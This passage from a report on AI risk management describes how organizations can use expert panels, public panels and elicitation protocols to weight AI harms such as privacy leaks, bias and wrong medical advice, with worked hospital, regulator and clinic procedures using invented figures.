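SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, splits the question of how likely a harm is into smaller questions. Murray and colleagues described the general method, which uses the IDEA protocol. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their models separate the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. Experts estimate how AI changes each of these, given a system's scores on tests of hacking ability, and a simulation combines their estimates.

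In simplified form, the expected damage in a year is

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per attack

Suppose 50 groups each attack 10 hospitals a year, 2 percent of attacks succeed and each success costs $3 million. The expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attacks and raises the success rate to 3 percent, the expected damage rises to $90 million. A security specialist can dispute the 3 percent without having an opinion on the other numbers, and a hospital can check the $3 million against past ransom payments. The MIT panel was asked only a single question about cyberattacks, so readers can't dispute or check the parts of its answer separately.

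The drawback is that errors multiply. If each of the four estimates is 50% too high, the result is about five times the correct value. People may also forget that the factors are related. For example, attackers who try more often may choose easier targets. And a model covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought to include.

The method also takes a lot of expert time. Suppose a model has ten factors and the experts estimate each one for three levels of AI ability. The four-step question requires four numbers per estimate, so each expert gives 120 numbers, and under IDEA they give them all twice. Nine such models would need more than 2,000 answers from each expert. An organization can save time by asking experts only about the factors that affect the result most, or by getting answers from another source. Barrett and colleagues, for example, used language models as simulated experts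 alongside human ones.

### The record of AI forecasters

Forecasts of harm from AI are hard to score, but some forecasts of AI progress have been scored. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together domain experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored their answers to the short-term questions. Four of these questions were about AI progress: results on three benchmarks, and when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent, and the domain experts 24.6 percent. For the gold medal, a standard AI systems reached in 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

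Four related questions can't show which group is better in general, because a single surprise, how fast language models improved, could explain all four misses.

More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd looked at forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that models would reach 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 percent by September.

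An expert can be wrong about benchmarks and right about harm, or the other way round, so the MIT panel did not necessarily underestimate the harms too. Faster progress does make some harms more likely, particularly those that depend on a system's skill, such as help with cyberattacks. But harm also depends on how many people use the systems, what they want from them and how well others defend themselves. Better models can make a failure less likely in each conversation while wider use increases the total number of failures, as probably happened with chatbots and users in distress.

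The two records may even point in opposite directions. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters. In the tournament, the domain experts' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The experts' better record on AI progress is a reason to take their higher figure more seriously, but a weak one, because someone can correctly predict that a model will win a mathematics medal without being able to predict whether it will kill people.

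Other forecasts don't settle the matter either. Saeri and colleagues report that their panel's figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but a panel forecast of 10 percent would meet that standard if the platform's figure were anywhere from 1 to 100 percent. The tournament's forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent, but they counted only events that killed at least 800 million people, compared with one million in the MIT study.

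Since weights depend only on proportions, a forecasting error distorts them only if it affects some harms more than others. If faster progress triples cyberattacks and leaves discrimination unchanged, a regulator who used the old forecasts will give discrimination too much weight. Panel organizers can ask experts which harms would grow most if AI improved twice as fast as they expect, and recalculate the weights with those answers.

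A panel that answers repeatedly would also build up a track record. Saeri and colleagues recommend this for their study. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, already asks a standing group of experts about AI's progress and effects at regular intervals. Its short-term questions can eventually serve the same purpose as seeds if enough of them concern harms and not just capabilities.

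### What the public worries about

Experts and the public agree about some AI harms and disagree sharply about others. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center compared the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts, whom it found mainly through AI conferences. The table shows the share of each group that was extremely or very concerned.

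| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

The gap on jobs is the largest, and a difference in knowledge about AI doesn't fully explain it. The MIT panel also consisted of experts, and inequality and unemployment was one of only five risks to which it gave more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The results don't contradict each other, because the questions differed. But people who present research at AI conferences may well see jobs differently from people who specialize in AI risk, so an organization that consults experts has to decide which kind to ask.

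Neither kind of survey shows why people disagree. A worker may be more concerned about job loss than a researcher is because she thinks it is more likely, because she thinks it is worse, or because it would happen to her. Separate questions about likelihood and severity could at least distinguish the first two reasons.

Groups that report equal concern may also have different harms in mind. In both groups, 55 percent were highly concerned about bias, but a member of the public may picture a rejected job application, and a researcher a difference in error rates.

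The MIT panel left out the people it judged most vulnerable. Its members came mostly from universities and other research organizations, and 79 percent of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. A panel like this is reasonable for estimating probabilities, but it has no authority to decide how bad discrimination is compared with fraud. Saeri and colleagues suggest that future panels could be more representative of different stakeholder groups.

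### Language models as panelists

The MIT study made limited use of language models. Before experts revised their answers, they could read an AI-generated summary of the comments on a risk, with the original comments underneath. This saves time, but it gives the model some of the influence a Delphi facilitator has, because a summary with a phrase like "skepticism dominates" can sway experts who never read the twelve comments below it.

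Other researchers have replaced the panelists with language models. *Scalable Delphi* puts the models through the rounds of a Delphi panel in the roles of different experts, and *PSI-Delphi* uses them to produce weights. This is appealing given the calculation for SaferAI's models, because a language model can answer 2,000 questions in an afternoon and doesn't drop out.

The models are badly overconfident. In tests published in April 2026, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value at most 44 percent of the time. The human experts' 90 percent intervals in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment had similar coverage.

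Recalibration repaired the models' coverage. In general, this means asking a model many questions with known answers, measuring how far its intervals fall short, and widening its later intervals to match. If its errors follow a bell curve, intervals with 44 percent coverage have to become about 3.4 times as wide to reach 95 percent. A range of 15 to 25 leaks would then become about 3 to 37. The correction is easier to apply to models than to people, who would tire well before answering enough questions. It works only if the practice questions resemble the real ones and the model has not seen the answers in its training data.

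Averaging a panel's answers corrects for overconfidence when the panelists make different errors. Twelve copies of one model tend to make the same error, even if one is told to answer as a nurse and another as a lawyer, so their answers may agree closely and all be wrong. Using models from different companies would help somewhat, to the extent that they learned from different data.

Weights can't be recalibrated, because there is no list of correct answers to compare them with. The hospital could check how well simulated patients predict the weights that real patients give, but only by asking real patients. Even if the predictions were perfect, a simulated patient would lack a real patient's claim to be heard, which she has because the chatbot might leak her records or give her worse advice. The hospital could still use simulated patients to find confusing questions before the panel meets,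 when a mistake wouldn't deprive any patient of a say.

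## How a regulator or a deploying company could run the process

Official manuals explain how to elicit facts from experts, and official AI texts tell organizations to prioritize risks. Very little official advice covers how to get the weights needed to go from those facts to priorities.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) turns to experts when it lacks sufficient data on a food or animal health risk. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) contains protocols for Delphi, the Sheffield method (SHELF) and Cooke's classical model. *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes courses that taught these methods to EFSA staff, EFSA experts and experts from EU member states.

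EFSA scheduled four half-days for a workshop on Rift Valley fever, a livestock disease. One was a briefing for chief veterinary officers, two were elicitation sessions with specialists in viruses, epidemics and insects, and one was a feedback session. The specialists estimated quantities such as the share of infected animals that inspectors would clear for export.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) gives a task force's opinions and is not binding. It defines elicitation as quantifying expert judgments about "uncertain quantities", which covers the number of leaks but not how bad a leak is. The EPA has also elicited weights, in a project on setting priorities by people's likely exposure. Panelists ranked the EPA's criteria, then scored their importance, and could go back and change any answer. The organizers converted the scores into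 weights that summed to 100 percent. This process is close to what the hospital needs, except that later measurements might show which criteria predict exposure, while no measurement can show how much a leak should count.

### What the AI texts require

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. Its chapter *Framing Risk* defines risk much as Touzet and colleagues do, as likelihood combined with severity. NIST advises organizations to deal most urgently with the risks they consider highest, but leaves them to work out which those are.

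NIST is also revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A hospital that takes its list of harms from the next version may have to add misinformation as a harm.

In the European Commission's current text of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to estimate and evaluate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Someone must then judge both the remaining risk from each hazard and the system's overall remaining risk to be acceptable. Judging the overall risk requires some view of how serious a leak is compared with a biased decision, but the article provides no method for comparing them.

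Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some organizations to assess a high-risk AI system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. According to the article's text, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the assessment must describe the affected groups, the specific risks to them, the human oversight and the plans for when something goes wrong, but it doesn't have to rank the risks. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, notes that deployers must define their own method, and that the final law left out a European Parliament proposal to make them consult affected groups.

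Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed both to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and emergency patient triage. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the Article 9 duty starts on August 2, 2028. A European hospital would need a rights assessment for a chatbot that triages emergency patients, but not for one that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

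More detailed instructions are coming. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, dated November 16, 2026, invites comments until January 15, 2027 on a questionnaire that deployers will have to use. The draft follows Article 27's structure, so it probably won't produce weights either. A European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, was still awaiting public enquiry in February 2026, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

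Organizations seem to need the help. In interviews with providers, deployers and AI experts, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that existing assessments did not systematically consider risks to fundamental rights. Because the finding comes from interviews, it doesn't show how common the problem is. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which is mainly for public authorities, divides the work into five phases.

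*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) describes a method that deliberately avoids weights. The note advises researchers who apply for EU funding but is not official EU guidance. The method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, and doesn't average across rights (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). Like minimum scores, this prevents a good privacy score from hiding serious discrimination.

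But if Model A is "high" on privacy and "medium" on bias, and Model B is the reverse, the hospital still has to weigh the two rights to choose between the models, and it will do so without writing the weights down. The levels also contain trade-offs, because each one combines the harm's likelihood, reach, severity and difficulty of repair. Words like "high" are also vague, and Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers verbal descriptions of uncertainty inadequate on their own.

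### Choosing and paying the panel

Morgan also points out that nobody knows enough about some topics to make informed predictions. Before inviting experts, the hospital should ask what experience each estimate would draw on. Its nurses have seen thousands of patients misread dosage instructions, but nobody has watched patients use a medical chatbot for ten years. An estimate of long-term dependence would therefore be mostly guesswork, and it would be more honest to present a wide range of scenarios than a pooled number.

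Questions of fact and questions of value need separate sessions, and preferably separate people. A hospital with only two security specialists will probably need them on both panels, in which case they should answer the value questions first. A specialist who has just estimated that leaks will be common may rate each leak as worse, and the frequency of leaks would then affect the final weights twice.

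People who volunteer differ from those who decline. In the MIT study, about a fifth of the experts who received a personal or nominated invitation completed the survey. If the hospital invites 20 patients and takes the four who accept, it will probably get people with free time and strong opinions. It could instead telephone patients chosen at random from its appointment list, and keep inviting people until it has filled places reserved for, say, a patient who needs an interpreter and one who has no computer at home.

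Staff attend during paid hours, so without payment only the patients give up their own time. The hospital should pay them for that time and cover travel, child care and interpreting. The payment shouldn't depend on their answers, because paying for accuracy made little difference in the anchoring experiment described earlier, and answers to value questions can't be scored for accuracy. How payment itself affects the weights people assign is an open question, but without it the panel loses people who can't afford an unpaid afternoon.

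EFSA's *External experts* describes an independence policy for finding and preventing conflicts of interest. A hospital can copy the idea, but it has to distinguish a conflict of interest from a stake in the outcome. A patient whose records the chatbot might leak has a stake, which is the reason for inviting her, while a doctor who owns shares in one vendor has a conflict. An engineer who works for that vendor may know more about leaks than anyone on the panel, so the hospital should let her submit evidence and answer questions, but not give estimates.

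### Members who exaggerate

Suppose a security officer wants Model B and knows that it leaks less. In the earlier example, Model A won by 0.8 points when all twelve members counted equally. If the officer reports a privacy weight of 1 instead of his honest 0.55, the average moves 1.7 points toward Model B. His exaggerated answer alone is then enough to change the purchase, because Model B wins by 0.8.

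Nobody seems to have measured how often panelists on AI harms misstate their values to get the result they want. A single answer can't reveal it, because a panelist may sincerely care only about privacy. A hospital choosing between models can make this harder by withholding their test scores until every panelist has stated their values. A panelist who doesn't know which model leaks less can't choose weights to make a particular model win. He may still want a large privacy weight because it would bring his department money, so the hospital should decide the department's budget separately.

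Another defense is to calculate which model each member's weights favor and give each member one vote. Model A wins 8 to 4, and members can't change that by exaggerating. But the count ignores how strongly members feel, and with three or more models, they can again gain from misreporting.

Factual estimates are easier to protect from exaggeration, because the hospital can check them later. Seed questions give only limited protection, since an expert could answer them honestly to earn influence and then exaggerate the one estimate she cares about. The organizers should therefore tell the experts in advance that they will compare the real estimates with the first year's audit.

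### A procedure for the hospital

The hospital keeps its panel of twelve for the value judgments. The panel's four clinicians and two security staff also make the factual estimates, since about six people are enough for that, based on the evidence on group size.

1. Two staff members describe one typical harmful event for each dimension, fix both ends of each test scale and set a minimum score of 50. They also choose the pooling rules, giving patients half of the influence on values and each of the other three groups a sixth. The board approves all of this before anyone answers. (20 hours)
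2. All twelve members work alone, on paper or by phone. They first say which harms are missing from the list, then use swing weighting to compare the four events and answer one tradeoff question as a check. They see no test scores, frequencies or answers from other members. (45 minutes each)
3. The members meet with a facilitator who has no role in the purchase. She presents their reasons without names or numbers. After the discussion, everyone answers again in private. (2 hours each)
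4. Two weeks later, each member repeats two of the questions, and the organizers ask about any large change. (15 minutes each)
5. The six experts practice on ten quantities with feedback, then answer the four-step question for each kind of event. They see the vendor's report and one another's reasons only after their first answers. Following a discussion they answer again in private, and the hospital pools their distributions linearly with equal weights. (4 hours each)
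6. The organizers open the test scores, reject any model below a minimum, calculate the weights and test how firmly they support the choice. (10 hours)

Including the facilitator's 10 hours, the process takes 100 person-hours. At a hypothetical average of $75 an hour, plus $500 for travel, child care and interpreting, it would cost $8,000.

### The hospital's final weights

The panel's answers below are invented. Each member's badness figures sum to 100, and the table shows the average for each group. The last column shows which model would win if that group's values were combined with the pooled factual estimates.

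| Group | Leaked record | Biased decision | Toxic reply | Wrong medicine advice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 16 | 34 | 4 | 46 | Model A by 4.6 |
| Clinicians | 8 | 24 | 3 | 65 | Model A by 9.4 |
| Security staff | 32 | 20 | 4 | 44 | Model B by 4.9 |
| Lawyers | 20 | 34 | 5 | 41 | Model A by 2.3 |
| Pooled | 18 | 30 | 4 | 48 | Model A by 3.2 |

"Wrong medicine advice" is the event for robustness, in which a patient misspells a drug's name, gets a wrong answer and follows it.

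The experts estimate how many of these events would occur in a year with a model that scores 0 on the dimension. Multiplying their estimates by the pooled badness gives the final weights.

| Harm dimension | Events per year | Badness of one event | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 50 | 18 | 900 | 0.27 |
| Bias | 30 | 30 | 900 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | 80 | 4 | 320 | 0.10 |
| Robustness | 25 | 48 | 1,200 | 0.36 |

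Both models pass the minimum of 50 on every dimension. Model A scores 77.3 and Model B scores 74.2.

The experts are least sure about leaks. Suppose their pooled distribution for the number of leaks has a mean of 50 and a 90 percent range of about 16 to 113, and the logarithm of the count roughly follows a bell curve. With the other figures fixed, Model B becomes the better choice if there are more than about 70 leaks. If a computer draws leak counts from this distribution and recalculates the weights each time, Model A is the better choice in about 80 percent of draws.

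Learning the true number of leaks before buying would prevent, on average, about as much harm as avoiding two leaks a year. That could justify a short trial, but not a long delay. The hospital can buy Model A and check afterward. Model A scores 60 on privacy, so the 70 leaks correspond to 40 percent of that number, or 28 a year, from Model A. The hospital should audit the model's conversations, because complaints alone would miss many leaks, and reconsider if the audits point to more than 28 a year.

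The hospital publishes the questions, the pooling rules, the pooled answers with their ranges, the main reasons on each side and any declared conflicts. It should ask the lawyers and security staff before publishing their group averages, because each group has only two people and either one could work out the other's answer from the average.

When the vendor updates the software, the hospital needs new tests but not a new panel. If the way patients use the chatbot changes, for example because they can now upload clinic letters, the hospital needs new factual estimates. Otherwise the hospital could repeat the estimates every year and the value questions every three years, or sooner if someone identifies a harm that isn't on the list.

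### A procedure for a national regulator

A regulator's choice of which AI harms to inspect first affects many more people than a hospital's choice does, and the regulator can't assume that those people share the concerns of the hospital's patients. Touzet and colleagues outline one way to divide the work on advanced AI: developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and the regulator compares the results with the limits on tolerable risk that it set in advance. They leave the level of those limits to democratic deliberation. A values panel could inform that deliberation.

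For the factual questions, the regulator could recruit three panels of 12 experts, for example from health care, employment and finance. All 36 would answer the same core questions about every harm dimension, which avoids the MIT study's problem of different people rating different risks. Each panel would meet for four half-days, one half-day more than EFSA's specialists attended, because the experts would also answer at least 15 seed questions from several sources. The regulator would use the seed answers to report how well calibrated each panel is, and would switch from equal weights to performance weights only if performance weights did better on new questions.

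To elicit values, the regulator could draw 60 members of the public at random and pay them for 14 hours over two weekends. If people's badness figures for a harm have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 60 people has a standard error of about 2 points, compared with more than 4 for a panel of 12. A random 60 would include only about six people from a group that makes up a tenth of the population, so the regulator should recruit extra members from the groups most exposed to each harm and report their answers separately. A short survey asking 1,000 other people the same opening questions would show whether the 60 held unusual views when they arrived.

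The public panel would start with descriptions of single events, then compare them, and only then discuss reasons. The organizers would withhold the experts' estimates, the regulator's current budget and published rankings of AI risks from the public panel until it had given its final answers. The experts would give their first estimates before seeing incident counts or one another's answers. After both panels finished, the regulator's board would set the official values in public and explain any departure from the public panel's values.

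The regulator would publish its plan before the first session. Afterward it would release all the anonymized answers, their averages and spread, a list of the experts and their interests, and the code, so that critics could rerun the calculation with their own values. It could repeat the factual estimates every year, since AI is changing quickly, and convene a new public panel every three years.

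In a rough budget with invented figures, the process costs $300,000: $86,400 for the experts (576 hours at $150), $33,600 for the public panel (840 hours at $40), $15,000 for the survey, $120,000 for staff, and $45,000 for rooms, travel and interpreters.

### The cheapest version

A small clinic can't spend $8,000 on weights, but it could ask six people (two patients, two clinicians, a security specialist and a lawyer) to each spend 45 minutes filling in a form alone. The form describes the four events and asks everyone to rank them and give them points. The clinicians and the security specialist also answer the four-step question for each count. Including four hours for the organizer, this takes 8.5 hours of work in total and costs about $640 at the hospital's rate.

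Anchoring is limited because participants don't see the vendor's figures, the test scores or each other's answers. The organizer should phone anyone whose estimate is far from the rest and ask what they counted, without mentioning the other estimates. Such a call would have revealed that the lawyer was counting patients instead of leaks.

To guard against overconfidence, the organizer averages the experts' whole distributions and then checks whether the choice would stay the same with much wider ranges. In the experiment with IT professionals, experts' 90 percent ranges contained the truth only 44 percent of the time. If errors follow a bell curve, those ranges should have been about 2.8 times as wide to contain the truth 90 percent of the time. Pooling widens the ranges somewhat, but three experts may well share the same error.

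The clinic skips the discussion, where a nurse might have mentioned that patients paste whole letters into the chat. It also has no practice round or retest, so it can't tell how reliable its panel is, and two patients can't represent the people most exposed to bias. The form is good enough when one model scores best under almost any reasonable weights. Here Model A leads by only 3.2 points, so the clinic could treat the models as roughly tied and spend its remaining money on testing them for leaks.
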